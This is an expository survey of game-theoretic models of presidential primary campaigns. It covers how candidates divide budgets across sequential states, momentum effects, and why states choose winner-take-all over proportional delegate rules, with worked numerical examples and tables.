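Suppose a candidate's rivals spend $1 per delegate in two states, one with 40 delegates and one with 10. If the candidate matches them, the chance of winning each state is 50%. Spending 10% more raises that chance to 52.4% in either state. The increase costs four times as much in the large state and brings four times as many expected delegates, so each extra dollar buys the same number of expected delegates in both states.

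If voters decide independently, as Brams and Davis assume, the same 10% increase would raise the chance of winning by more in the large state. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail apply the spending formula to the state as a whole, so in their model a large state is no more sensitive to spending than a small one. The election results that Gelman and colleagues analysed fit this assumption better than Brams and Davis's.

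The result depends on all states being equally close. Otherwise, delegate-maximising candidates would favour the closer ones, as they do when all states vote at once.

Anbarci and colleagues also extend their result to a family of formulas in which a candidate's spending x counts as x to the power α. A higher α makes the outcome more sensitive to differences in spending. A candidate who spends twice as much as a single rival wins 67% of the time when α = 1 and 80% of the time when α = 2. They state that proportional spending is an equilibrium for any positive α.

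That claim is too broad. Take α = 2, three equal states, and two candidates with $1 million and $3 million. If both spend proportionally, the poorer candidate is outspent three to one everywhere, has a 10% chance in each state and expects to win 0.3 states. Putting the whole million into the first state would match the rival's spending there, giving the poorer candidate a 50% chance of winning it and an expected total of 0.5 states. The proof fails because it shows only that an extra dollar has the same effect in every state. When α is above 1, moving a large sum can still help even if moving a small one does not.

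*Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* supports the narrower claim for two players who divide their budgets all at once. It shows that an equilibrium in fixed plans always exists if the exponent is at most 1 in every contest, and gives examples in which none exists when only one contest has a higher exponent. The proportional result can therefore be relied on for exponents up to 1. Above that, a candidate with little money may do best to spend it all in one state, as many long-shot candidates do in Iowa or New Hampshire.

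### Candidates who maximise their chance of winning

For a win-maximising candidate, the value of a state depends on who has won the earlier ones. Anbarci and colleagues illustrate this with two candidates, A and B, who each have a budget of 100. They compete in four winner-take-all states, one worth two delegates and three worth one each, and need three of the five delegates for a majority.

Suppose the large state votes first and A wins it. A then needs any one of the three small states, and B needs all three. Both candidates divide their remaining money equally among the small states, which are interchangeable. With equal budgets, B wins all three with probability 1/8, so A's chance of the nomination is 7/8. If A had lost the large state, that chance would have been 1/8.

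Winning the large state is therefore worth 75 percentage points. Each candidate should spend there until an extra dollar is worth the same as a dollar saved. If both candidates spend x in the large state, an extra dollar from A raises A's chance of winning it by 1/(4x), which is worth 3/4 × 1/(4x). If A saves that dollar, it raises A's chance in each small state by 1/(4(100 − x)). A one-point rise in A's chance in all three small states adds 3/4 of a point to A's chance of the nomination, whether A is ahead or behind, so saving the dollar is worth 3/4 × 1/(4(100 − x)). The two values are equal when x = 50.

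Each candidate thus spends 50 in the large state and plans to spend 16.7 in each small one, whereas proportional spending would be 40, 20, 20 and 20. The candidates' spending is instead proportional to the states' Banzhaf power, which has a ratio of 3:1:1:1. The large state decides the race in six of the eight possible combinations of the other three states' results, and each small state does so in two of eight.

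If B spends 40 in the large state and A spends 50, A's chance of winning the nomination is 50.7%, so the proportional plan is not a disastrous mistake here.

Spending errors can reduce a candidate's chances much more when the large state votes last. If A and B have each won one of the first two states, whoever wins the last state will have at least three delegates, whatever happens in the third. Both candidates should therefore save everything for the last state. A candidate who spent proportionally would instead put a third of the remaining money into the third state. Against an equally rich rival who saved everything, that candidate would have a 40% chance of the nomination instead of 50%.

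If A has won the first two states, A needs only one of the remaining two and B needs both. The delegate counts of the remaining states no longer matter, so each candidate should divide their money equally between them.

The working paper shows that proportional spending fails but does not calculate the rest of the plan, which can be found by working backwards from the last state. Each candidate should spend a sixth of the budget in the first state and a fifth of the remaining money in the second. With a budget of 100, that is 16.7 in each state, leaving 66.7. After a 1-1 split, both candidates should save all of this for the last state. After a 2-0 start, they should set aside 33.3 for each of the last two states. The two cases are equally likely, so on average the candidates set aside 16.7 for the third state and 50 for the last.

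These averages again match Banzhaf power. Voting in turn affects when a state's power becomes clear. Before anyone votes, the third state has a one-in-four chance of deciding the race. Once two states have voted, that chance is either zero or one half, and candidates spend there accordingly.

Candidates also spend less than they plan to, because the race can end early. If the large state votes first and its winner also wins the second state, the nomination is settled and candidates spend nothing in the last two states. The table compares planned spending with the average amount candidates would spend if they stopped once someone had a majority.

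| Delegates, in voting order | Proportional plan | Average plan of win-maximising candidates | Average amount actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 50, 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 50, 16.7, 8.3, 4.2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 20, 20, 20, 40 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7, 50 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7, 41.7 |

In the first row, the candidates plan identically for the three small states, but the second state to vote receives four times as much spending as the last. Higher recorded spending in early states therefore does not by itself prove that candidates valued those states more.

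### How general the failure is

Anbarci and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four up, there is a distribution of delegates for which win-maximising candidates do not spend in proportion to each state's delegates. Their proof gives the last state three delegates and every other state one. If two candidates alternate wins until two states remain, neither leads by more than one delegate, so the last state will decide the race whoever wins the second-to-last. Proportional spending would waste a quarter of the remaining money on the second-to-last state.

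With exactly four states, the last state in this example has three of the six delegates, which breaks the paper's rule that no state may hold half. The 1-1-1-2 contest covers the four-state case instead. The theorem also covers more than two candidates, which creates no difficulty if the extra candidates have no money. But if they are well funded, a third candidate may still be able to force a tie, and the next-to-last state can keep some value.

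Even three states are enough if they are unequal. In the earlier example with 45, 45 and 10 delegates, candidates maximising their chance of winning would plan to spend a third of their money in each state.

The theorem shows only that proportional spending fails for some distributions. In a calendar of 50 states with none dominant, the candidates' opening plans would probably be close to proportional, as Banzhaf power is. Larger departures should come late in a close race, when only a few states remain and one of them may suddenly become decisive or irrelevant. They should also appear once a candidate has secured a majority, because win-maximising candidates would then stop spending, while delegate-maximising candidates would continue at the planned rate.

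This result depends heavily on winner-take-all rules. Suppose instead that two candidates compete in states that divide their delegates exactly by vote share, and that each share equals p plus a random swing that spending doesn't affect. If B spends proportionally, A gets the most delegates it can by doing the same, whatever the swings are, so proportional spending also gives A the best chance of a majority. Win-maximising candidates therefore spend proportionally too, and the large state in the 2-1-1-1 contest gets 40 instead of 50.

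In these models, a candidate's goal does not affect spending under a proportional rule, but it can under a winner-take-all rule. Actual proportional rules are not exactly proportional because they use thresholds and rounding.

### Contests between equal states

When all states have the same number of delegates, the two goals lead to the same plan even under winner-take-all. In *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games*, Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon (2019) studied two candidates with fixed budgets who compete in an odd number of equal states until one has won a majority. In the only equilibrium, each candidate spends the same amount in every state that votes before the race is decided.

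*Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* (Klumpp and Konrad, 2018), an earlier version of the work, shows that two opposing considerations cancel exactly. Candidates have a reason to save money for late states, because a late state can settle the whole race while a loss in the first can still be made up. But the race may be over before the last states vote, and any money saved for them would then be wasted.

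Their proof compares two consecutive states. Suppose B spends $10 in each, and A plans to spend $15 in one and $5 in the other. A has a 20% chance (60% × 33.3%) of winning both and a 26.7% chance (40% × 66.7%) of losing both. If A spends $10 in each, both chances are 25%. A is then more likely to win both and less likely to lose both, which must help A whatever the score. The same change improves any plan that spends different amounts in two consecutive states, so only an even plan can be best.

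In these models, a candidate who loses the first state becomes less likely to win the nomination but has the same chance as before in the next state. An early win does not create momentum, meaning it does not raise the winner's chances in later states. Early wins do raise those chances in models where candidates decide their total spending as they go along.

The result holds for a wide range of contest success functions. In the family with exponent α, it requires α ≤ 1, according to Klumpp (2021), in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*. Li and Zheng (2022), in *Even-Split Strategy in Sequential Colonel Blotto Games*, examined the same plan in a more general setting. According to the summary in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024), they found that even spending remains a sound strategy when players have incomplete information about how their rivals are dividing resources.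 This makes the prediction more plausible for real campaigns, which learn about each other's spending late and imperfectly.

A longer calendar usually helps the richer candidate, because a run of lucky results in a few states matters less. A candidate with twice the other's money wins each state with a probability of two-thirds. Over many states, this advantage makes winning the nomination nearly certain.

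However, Klumpp and Konrad found that the effect can reverse if candidates have some support without spending anything. In one of their examples, the candidates have budgets of 3 and 1, and each gets the equivalent of one free unit of spending in every state. As the number of states grows, the candidates spend less in each one, and the free support comes to outweigh the spending.

| Number of equal states | Richer candidate's chance of the nomination: budgets of 2 and 1, no free support | Richer candidate's chance of the nomination: budgets of 3 and 1, with free support |
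|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 63.2% |
| 21 | 94.4% | 58.0% |

Whether candidates spend evenly across states also depends on when the race ends. Primaries often end before anyone has a majority of delegates, because trailing candidates withdraw. Klumpp modelled a race won by the first candidate to get a given number of victories ahead. Suppose two candidates with equal budgets need a lead of two. When they are level, they can expect four more contests, and each spends a quarter of their remaining money on the next one. When either leads by one, they can expect three, and each spends a third.

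If the race kept returning to a tie, a candidate who started with 100 would spend 25, 25, 12.5, 12.5 and so on. Candidates concentrate their money in early contests because they don't know how long the race will last, even though their budgets are fixed and victories bring no momentum. Klumpp obtained this equilibrium only for α of 1/2 or less, and confirmed part of it numerically.

### Proportional spending without proportional delegates

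In a simple example, two delegate-maximising candidates with budgets of 60 and 40 compete in ten winner-take-all states of equal size. The richer candidate spends 6 in each state and the poorer spends 4. The richer candidate has a 60% chance of winning each state and receives 60% of the delegates on average.

The result of a single race has a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points around that average. The poorer candidate wins a majority of the delegates 16.6% of the time, and the two tie 20.1% of the time. With 50 equal states instead of ten, the standard deviation would fall to 6.9 points. If the states divided their delegates by vote share, and p were that share, the result would be 60-40 every time.

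Under winner-take-all, even a candidate's average share of the delegates can differ from their share of the vote, because a very small lead can give them a 60% chance of finishing first. If the final vote share typically differs from the forecast by five points, as in the earlier comparison of the two rules, a candidate with a 60% chance in each state would expect only 51.3% of the vote but would receive 60% of the delegates on average.

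Expected delegates in this model depend on spending, and voter support has no separate role. The model could include support by making a popular candidate's dollars count for more. If each dollar of the poorer candidate were worth $1.50 of the rival's in every state, the poorer candidate would do as well as someone with a budget of 60, and the race would be even. Both would still spend proportionally, so a candidate's popularity could change who wins without changing how either candidate divides their money, provided that it was the same in every state.

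### Rewarding candidates for extra delegates

Anbarci and colleagues consider proportional spending desirable and suggest encouraging it by paying candidates for the delegates they win. For example, a nominee who won more delegates in the primaries might receive more funding for the general election. They expect this reward to work at the margin, by making candidates who care only about winning behave more like delegate-maximisers.

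The 1-1-1-2 contest shows how large the reward would have to be. Suppose the nomination is worth 1 to each candidate and each delegate brings a reward of r, even to a candidate who loses the nomination. If the candidates split the first two states, the third is worth r, and the last is worth 1 + 2r because it has two delegates and also decides the nomination. Candidates divide their remaining money in proportion to these values, so they spend r / (1 + 3r) of it in the third state.

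| Reward per delegate, where the nomination is worth 1 | Share of remaining money spent in the third state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 30% |
| Proportional spending | 33.3% |

A modest reward brings some money back to a state that candidates would otherwise ignore. But at a reward of 0.1 per delegate, when all five delegates together are worth half as much as the nomination, the third state gets less than a quarter of its proportional share. The party would have to make a single delegate worth more than the nomination to bring spending close to proportional. If only the nominee could collect the reward, as with extra funding for the general election, the incentive would be even weaker for a candidate who expected to lose.

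Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail add that candidates may need little encouragement to seek delegates beyond a majority. They cite Hillary Clinton, who kept trying to win the remaining Democratic primaries in 2016 after securing more than enough delegates, apparently to enter the general election with a strong finish. The example suggests that candidates value these extra delegates, but it is only one case, and it comes from a party that divides its delegates proportionally, whereas the article describes the primaries as winner-take-all. Under the Democratic rules, whether a candidate maximised delegates or the chance of winning should have mattered much less until the nomination was decided.

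## Models in which early wins bring momentum

Early wins bring momentum in models where candidates can keep the money they don't spend, or where winning early attracts extra donations or votes. In models with fixed budgets and equal states, a candidate who wins the first state is no more likely than before to win the second.

### Candidates who can keep their money

Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, studied two equally strong candidates competing in an odd number of winner-take-all states. Every state counts the same, and whoever wins most of them gets the nomination. In the simplest version, a candidate's chance of winning a state is again x / (x + y). But the candidates have no fixed budget, and they decide before each contest how much to spend. Each tries to maximise the chance of winning the nomination minus the cost of campaigning, with the nomination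 valued at 1.

The solution for three states starts with the last one and works backward. If each candidate has won one state, the third decides the race. When both spend x there, extra spending raises a candidate's chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4x). The prize is worth 1, so extra spending stops being worthwhile when this rate falls to 1, at x = 0.25. Each candidate then spends 0.25 for an even chance at the prize, so a tied race is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each.

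In the second state, the leader, who won the first, gets 1 by winning again and 0.25 by losing, so a win is worth 0.75. The trailing candidate gets 0.25 by winning and nothing by losing. Candidates spend in proportion to what they stand to gain, so the leader spends three times as much (0.141 versus 0.047) and wins 75% of the time.

After costs, winning the first state is worth 0.672 and losing it 0.016. Each candidate spends a quarter of the difference there, or 0.164.

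| State | Position | Spending by each candidate | Expected spending by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Level | 0.164 | 0.328 |
| Second | One candidate ahead | 0.141 (leader), 0.047 (trailing) | 0.188 |
| Third | Level, which happens 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Expected total spending is 0.64. If all three states voted on one day, each candidate would spend 0.125 in every state, for a total of 0.75.

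The trailing candidate spends less in the second state because winning it only leads to an expensive third contest. If the money had no other use, as in the models with fixed budgets, a tied race would be worth 0.5 to each candidate, so both would gain 0.5 by winning the second state and would spend equally there. When money does have another use, winning the second state also saves the leader the 0.25 cost of the third. The trailing candidate would have to bear that cost after winning, which reduces the benefit of catching up.

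The effect is stronger with more states. With 49 states, each candidate spends 0.178 in the first, about 56% of their expected total. The winner of the first state has an 81% chance of winning the second and about a 90% chance of winning the nomination. In the fourth state, a candidate who has lost the first three spends about one five-thousandth as much as the leader. Doubling the number of states hardly changes these figures, because the race is usually effectively over long before anyone has a majority.

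These results depend on voters responding strongly to money. If spending x counts only as √x (an exponent α of 0.5), a lead is harder to defend and the first state matters less.

| With 49 equal states | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First state's share of expected spending | 56% | 19% |
| First winner's chance of the nomination | 90% | 75% |
| Number of states that receive three-quarters of spending | 2 | 7 |

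Real campaigns fall somewhere between fixed and optional spending. Klumpp and Konrad point out that public funding often comes as a lump sum and that US candidates have few other uses for leftover campaign money. They suggest early spending and momentum should be weaker where budgets are tight. A candidate who keeps raising money during the season fits the optional model better.

Klumpp and Konrad also considered candidates who choose their budgets before the first contest and cannot add to them. These candidates spend evenly across states, but in a long race between equals, building the two budgets can cost almost as much as the nomination is worth. In Klumpp and Polborn's long races, the cost is about 63% of the nomination's value.

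In Klumpp and Polborn's model, early luck rarely carries a weaker candidate to the nomination. When each of one candidate's dollars is worth $1.20 of the rival's and 19 states vote one after another, the stronger candidate wins the nomination 97% of the time, compared with less than 60% if all the states vote at once. The weaker candidate spends so little in the first state (0.006, against 0.052) that the stronger one wins it 91% of the time. After an upset, the stronger candidate keeps competing and the two candidates' spending jumps to 0.189 and 0.129 in the second state, so a surprise in Iowa could make New Hampshire the more expensive contest. However, the model assumes that both candidates know from the start who is stronger. Klumpp and Polborn concede that when nobody knows, early wins may convince people that the weaker campaigner is the better one.

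As evidence, they compared early and late primaries in ten nomination races from 1976 to 2004. If leads grow, the eventual nominee should win a larger share of the primaries in April and May than of those in February and March. In their figures, the share rose in seven races, fell in two and stayed the same in one. This is weak support, because a nominee whose rivals have dropped out would win the late primaries even without momentum.

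Early wins can still bring momentum when delegates are divided proportionally. Suppose that each of three states has ten delegates and the winner always gets six. A candidate who wins two states finishes with 16 delegates to 14, so the nomination still goes to whoever wins more states, and candidates should spend exactly as they would under winner-take-all. Proportional division matters because margins vary. A candidate who loses the first state by 51% to 49% is almost level in delegates and has little reason to spend less afterward, whereas under winner-take-all the same result would leave the candidate with none of the state's delegates. A heavy defeat could discourage a candidate under either rule.

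A more serious difficulty is that Iowa and New Hampshire are small. In Klumpp and Polborn's model, every state counts equally, and the first is important because winning it gives a candidate the lead. In the earlier example with 12, 9, 6 and 2 delegates, the smallest state could never decide the outcome, so candidates in this model would spend nothing there even if it voted first. A small early state can attract heavy spending only if its result changes something besides the delegate count.

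### Success that brings money and votes

In 1982, Brams and Davis modelled a series of primaries between candidates with equal resources. Strumpf (2002), in *Strategic competition in sequential election contests*, summarises their result as an equilibrium with "equal spending in every election". Brams and Davis also collected data on spending in 1976 and 1980. Hummel and Holden (2013) report in *Optimal Primaries* that, in these data, candidates concentrated on states with early primaries, and rivals in 1976 spent similar amounts to one another in each state. The 1976 figures therefore fit a model in which rivals match each other's spending, but not one in which every state receives the same amount.

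If support carries over from one state to the next, an early state can be worth far more than its own delegates. Suppose a state with 20 delegates votes first, states with a total of 2,000 delegates follow, and each extra point of the vote in the first state raises a candidate's vote in every later state by a tenth of a point. Under proportional division, the extra point brings the candidate 0.2 delegates in the first state and 2 in the later states.

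The table shows how many delegates a candidate can expect to gain from one more percentage point of the vote in the first state, and from one more point in a later state worth 50 delegates. Under winner-take-all, both gains are about eight times as large as under proportional rules if the candidates are evenly matched and the vote is as uncertain as in the earlier comparison of the two rules.

| Delegate rule | First state, directly | First state, through carry-over | Later state with 50 delegates |
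|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional everywhere | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Winner-take-all everywhere | 1.6 | 16 | 4 |
| Proportional first, winner-take-all later | 0.2 | 16 | 4 |

In every row, a point in the first state is worth more than four times as much as a point in the later state. The delegate rule hardly affects the comparison, because the first state's own delegates account for little of a point's value there. The last row resembles the Republican calendar, which bans winner-take-all in early contests. Without carry-over, the ban would make a vote in the first state worth a twentieth of one in the later state. Even modest carry-over reverses that, so the ban may do little to discourage early spending. The carry-over of a tenth of a point is only an illustration, and the measurements discussed later are a better guide to its size.

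Support can carry over from one contest to the next through fundraising. In *A Dynamic Model of Presidential Nomination Campaigns* (1980), Aldrich assumed that spending brings electoral success and that success, especially beating expectations, makes it easier to raise more money. Suppose a candidate has a $4 million fundraising lead, and the extra votes it brings raise the lead by a quarter after each contest. The lead grows to $5 million, then $6.25 million. Aldrich proved that any campaign with this kind of feedback is unstable. Most candidates drop out, while a few, and always at least one, gain momentum.

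The same feedback makes it unrealistic to assume a fixed budget. If a dollar spent in Iowa helps raise another before New Hampshire, a campaign that saves that dollar for later states gives up the extra money, even if those states have more delegates.

Voters may also respond directly to early results. Bartels, in *Candidate Choice* (1987), used surveys taken during the 1984 Democratic race, in which Gary Hart challenged the front-runner, Walter Mondale. In Bartels's model, support for Hart depended on how inclined a voter already was to oppose Mondale, combined with how likely the voter thought Hart was to win the nomination. The model tracked changes in Hart's support better than one based on how warmly people rated the two candidates, even though it used no opinions about Hart's merits. It implies that a surprise win helps a challenger mainly among voters who already wanted an alternative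 to the front-runner.

Another explanation is that later voters learn from earlier ones. In the model of *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, voters are unsure how good the candidates are, and those in late states use early results to infer what voters in early states knew. A candidate gains momentum only by doing better than expected, because later voters learn nothing new from an expected win. Campaigns therefore have a reason to spend where expectations are low, as well as where they can finish first.

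Learning doesn't always make the order of states important. Klumpp and Polborn cite a result by Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione (2000) that sequential and simultaneous elections have essentially the same voting equilibria if voters fully account for what their votes can affect. Most models of momentum through learning avoid this result because voters in them simply choose the candidate they currently like best. Klumpp and Polborn also doubt that primary voters behave like diners choosing the busier of two restaurants, because voters care about which candidate is finally nominated rather than about making the right choice for themselves, as diners do.

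Delegate rules have little direct influence on how early wins bring momentum, because donors, journalists and later voters can see the vote count however a state divides its delegates. If news coverage goes mostly to the candidate who finishes first, even a strictly proportional state works like a winner-take-all contest for publicity.

### Candidates who are strong in late states

Strumpf identified an effect that works against early momentum. In the model, two candidates compete in a series of states, each of which costs a fixed amount to contest, and either candidate can quit at any time. Winning a state doesn't change anyone's support elsewhere.

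Suppose the late favourite has a 20% chance of beating the early favourite in the first state, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. If neither could quit, each would win the nomination half the time. But suppose contesting a state costs 0.21, where the nomination is worth 1. If the candidates split the first two states, the early favourite quits, because a 20% chance of winning the third is worth less than the cost of contesting it. The late favourite then needs to win only one of the first two states, which raises their chance of the nomination to 60%. If each state costs 0.25 to contest, the early favourite doesn't enter at all.

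A candidate favoured in later states has an advantage because they can credibly commit to staying in the race. They are expected to lose the first state and still have favourable states ahead, while an early favourite who loses there faces only harder contests.

Strumpf found a similar advantage when candidates choose how much to spend, as in Klumpp and Polborn's model. With the same three states, his formulas give the late favourite a 55% chance of the nomination. The late favourite spends more than twice as much as the rival in the first state, raising their own chance of winning it from 20% to 35%. After winning there, the late favourite outspends the rival nine to one in the second state. If the early favourite wins the first state instead, that candidate outspends the rival by only three to two, because the late favourite still has a strong state to come. If all three states voted at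 once, the candidates would match each other's spending in every state and the race would be even again.

The advantage has limits, since a candidate who is almost certain to lose the first state, and whose strength lies partly in the second, can have a less than even chance of winning. Strumpf deliberately left carry-over out of the model, so how the two effects balance in a real race is an empirical question.

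His main example is the 1976 Republican race between President Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan. Ford began with more money and better polls, and many early states favoured him. He won the first four. But Reagan won North Carolina and Texas and kept the race competitive until the final contests, which included his home state, California. Ford still won the nomination, so the case shows that good prospects in late states can keep a candidate in the race, but not that they are enough to win.

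Strumpf also noted that in 11 contested races since 1972, five nominees had lost Iowa and five had lost New Hampshire, which counts against the simplest version of momentum. He added that no recent nominee had come from an early state, but Iowa and New Hampshire together have only about 1.4% of the US population, so few nominees would come from them anyway.

A candidate whose strongest states vote late benefits most when early states are proportional and late ones are winner-take-all, as Republican rules allow. Suppose each state has 100 delegates and every result is 60% to 40%. The candidate falls 20 delegates behind with each loss in a proportional state, but gains 100 on the opponent with each win in a winner-take-all state. If every state is proportional, as in Democratic primaries, the candidate needs a late win by a similar margin to make up for each early loss. A Democrat with strong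 late states therefore has less to gain from waiting than a Republican in the same position.

### Races with several candidates

Races often begin with several serious candidates, some of whom appeal to the same voters. *Learning and Coordination in the Presidential Primary System* (Deltas, Herrera and Polborn, 2015) examines how the primary calendar affects such races. In its model, candidates differ in political position and quality. Voters know the candidates' positions, but voters in each state have to judge quality from imperfect local news. Those who vote later also learn from earlier results.

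Suppose that 55% of voters want an outsider and 45% want an establishment candidate. If two outsiders split their side's vote 30-25, the establishment candidate finishes first even though most voters would prefer either outsider. If one state votes early, the outsider who trails there can drop out, and the other then wins by 55% to 45%. But the better outsider may lose the early state by chance and drop out. The estimates imply that, when voters care much more about position than quality, the better of two similar candidates finishes ahead in a single early state about 79% of the time among Democrats and 65% among Republicans.

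The 2008 Democratic race illustrates how votes can move when a candidate withdraws. Deltas and colleagues cite a Missouri poll, taken shortly before John Edwards withdrew, that put Hillary Clinton at 47%, Barack Obama at 38% and Edwards at 11%. A week later Obama won the state by 49.3% to 47.1%. Clinton's share had barely changed, and Obama had gained about as much as Edwards had lost.

To compare calendars, they estimated the model from contested races in both parties between 2000 and 2012, then simulated races with two similar candidates and a rival whose position no one else shared. The table shows how often each calendar selects the candidate who would beat each of the others one-on-one if voters knew every candidate's quality.

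| Calendar | Preferred candidate wins, Democrats | Preferred candidate wins, Republicans | Lone rival wins, Democrats | Lone rival wins, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state at a time | 86.3% | 78.4% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| All states at once | 56.3% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 98.3% |
| Two early states, then four regional groups | 85.8% | 73.8% | 41.3% | 44.7% |
| One state at a time, with an earlier exit for the third candidate | 89.6% | 79.1% | 38.2% | 42.9% |

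The exact percentages are unreliable. Among Democrats, the estimated noise in each state's news is 0.47, with a standard error of 6.4, and the Republican estimate is similarly uncertain. The ranking is more reliable, since it held under most of the changes that Deltas and colleagues made to their estimates. The main exception was that halving the importance of political position nearly eliminated the difference between calendars. Their simulations also leave out deals between candidates and other ways of avoiding a split vote before a single national primary.

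The simulations add up votes across equal-sized states and nominate whoever has the most. This is close to proportional division with no threshold, except that a real nominee needs a majority of delegates. When all states vote at once in the Democratic simulations, the lone rival averages only 42.6% of the vote, against 35.2% and 22.1% for the two similar candidates. Under a proportional rule, those shares would usually leave nobody with a majority, and the two similar candidates' delegates could still combine at the convention. Vote-splitting is much more dangerous under statewide winner-take-all, because the lone rival could turn the same votes into a large majority of delegates by finishing first in most states.

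Proportional division has a drawback here too, because third-placed candidates who keep winning delegates have more reason to stay in the race. The simulations suggest that candidates already leave too late. The Democrats' 15% threshold probably helps push third-placed candidates out.

This model does not include campaign spending, but it suggests where candidates should want to spend. Two candidates with the same base are competing first to stay in the race, so each gains most from money spent before the other drops out, even in a state with very few delegates. This gives them a reason to spend early under either rule, but that reason is stronger under winner-take-all, where a split vote can leave both without any delegates from a state.

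### Comparing the delegate rules within one model

Most of these models use a single delegate rule. Hummel and Holden's model is an exception, though it is about the order in which states should vote. It has two candidates, one better than the other. Some voters are loyal to a candidate regardless of quality, while neutral voters want the better candidate but have imperfect private information about who that is. Nobody knows how the loyal voters in each state divide between the candidates.

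Suppose that half of each state's voters are neutral, the rest are loyal to one candidate or the other, and 80% of the neutral voters have information pointing to the better candidate. Depending on how the loyal voters split, the better candidate receives between 40% and 90% of the vote, and the worse one between 10% and 60%. If a candidate receives more than 60%, neutral voters in later states can therefore tell that this candidate is better, and they all vote accordingly. If neither candidate does, they continue to rely on their own information.

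This kind of momentum depends on the margin of victory, whichever way the state awards its delegates. The delegate rule matters later, once neutral voters know which candidate is better. That candidate then averages 75% of the vote in the remaining states, which brings about three-quarters of their delegates under proportional division and all of them under winner-take-all. The candidate therefore secures a majority sooner under winner-take-all.

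Hummel and Holden found that, under both rules, the better candidate is most likely to win if the smallest states vote first, because more voters can then learn from the early results. Their proof assumes that states differ only in size and that loyal voters vary in a particular way.

An extension of the model adds campaign spending by candidates who have equal budgets and must commit all their money before the first state votes. In equilibrium, they divide their money among the states in the same way, so their spending cancels out and the best order of states stays the same. Hummel and Holden did not work out which states receive the most money, or whether that depends on the delegate rule. Predicting how a rule change would affect early spending therefore still requires adapting models built for winner-take-all contests.

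## Why states choose winner-take-all

In the models so far, each state's delegate rule is fixed. In practice, state parties and legislatures choose the rules within limits set by the national parties. One state's best choice may depend on what the others choose, so choosing a rule is also a game, with the states as players.

In 2007 a *New York Times* editorial complained that presidential candidates could easily skip New York. Republicans there used winner-take-all, so a candidate who expected to lose by 50% to 40% would get no delegates and might not compete. The editorial proposed dividing delegates by the statewide vote instead. Wainer and Gelman's *A Catch-22 in Assigning Primary Delegates* doubted that this would help. Under proportional division, the winner of an expensive state might lead by only one or two delegates, so a sensible campaign would spend its money in a state where it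 could win all the delegates.

### The nine-voter example

Their argument rests on an example in which nine people vote between two candidates, and each voter is equally likely to choose either. One person's vote decides the result only if the other eight split four to four. That happens in 70 of the 256 possible combinations of those eight votes, a probability of about 0.273.

Suppose three of the nine voters form a bloc. They vote among themselves first, then cast all three votes for the candidate most of them prefer. A member's vote matters if the other two members disagree, which has a probability of 1/2, and the bloc can change the overall result. The bloc can do so if the six outsiders split 4-2, 3-3 or 2-4, as they do in 50 of 64 combinations. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.391, so members have gained a good deal of influence. A bloc of five would make the other four voters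 irrelevant, but each member's chance of affecting the result would be slightly lower, at 0.375, because four colleagues are less likely to split evenly than two.

The bloc also reduces the outsiders' influence. An outsider's vote now matters only if exactly one of the other five outsiders sides with the bloc, which has a probability of 0.156. The outsiders therefore have a reason to form their own blocs. If all nine voters join blocs of three, a vote matters only when it decides its own bloc and the other two blocs disagree, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

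| Number of three-voter blocs | Chance that a bloc member's vote decides | Chance that an outsider's vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.273 |
| One | 0.391 | 0.156 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.25 | – |

Wainer and Gelman call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if none had. Three voters who form a bloc each raise their chance of casting the deciding vote from 0.273 to 0.391 if nobody else has formed one, and from 0.156 to 0.25 if one other group has. If both other groups have, forming one makes no difference. Forming a bloc therefore never hurts its members and usually helps them, but when everyone does it, everyone's chance falls from 0.273 to 0.25. A state that switches to winner-take-all is like three voters who form a bloc.

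Wainer and Gelman point out that the result depends on close races. Suppose the three voters in one state each have an 80% chance of preferring candidate A, while the other six are still undecided. Forming a bloc lowers the probability that a vote in that state decides the outcome from 0.259 to 0.25, because the other two members now agree most of the time. Wainer and Gelman's example was Hillary Clinton, then a senator from New York. Winner-take-all would serve Democrats there better if they expected a close race, but if they were almost certain that Clinton would win the state, proportional division could give their votes more influence, although it would cost her delegates.

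States that prefer proportional division would do best to adopt it together. Wainer and Gelman pointed to a law Maryland passed in April 2007, under which the state would award its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of all electoral votes had made the same commitment. Such a condition protects a state from giving up its bloc while others keep theirs.

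### A more general model

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *The winner-take-all dilemma*, showed that the problem arises even when voters do not choose as if by coin toss. Their model has two candidates and any number of states, each with a fixed number of delegates. Before anyone votes, each state picks a rule for allocating its delegates. It can pick any rule under which a candidate never loses delegates by winning more votes. The candidate with more delegates overall wins. Each state wants as many of its own voters as possible, on average, to get the candidate they prefer.

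The proof holds even if states lean towards one candidate and their results are correlated. It requires only that every combination of margins is possible, however unlikely, and that no state has more than half of the delegates.

Under these conditions, winner-take-all is the best choice for every state. Suppose 55% of a state's voters prefer candidate A to candidate B. Moving a delegate from B to A never lowers A's chance of winning and may raise it, so the state serves most of its voters best by giving A every delegate. The same reasoning applies to any majority, whatever rules other states use. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant strategy because it never does worse than any alternative and sometimes does better.

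States lose collectively because winner-take-all ignores margins. A state whose voters prefer A by 51% to 49% has little at stake but counts as much as an equally large state whose voters prefer B by 90% to 10%. Every state could gain if each had less say when its voters were almost evenly divided and more when they largely agreed.

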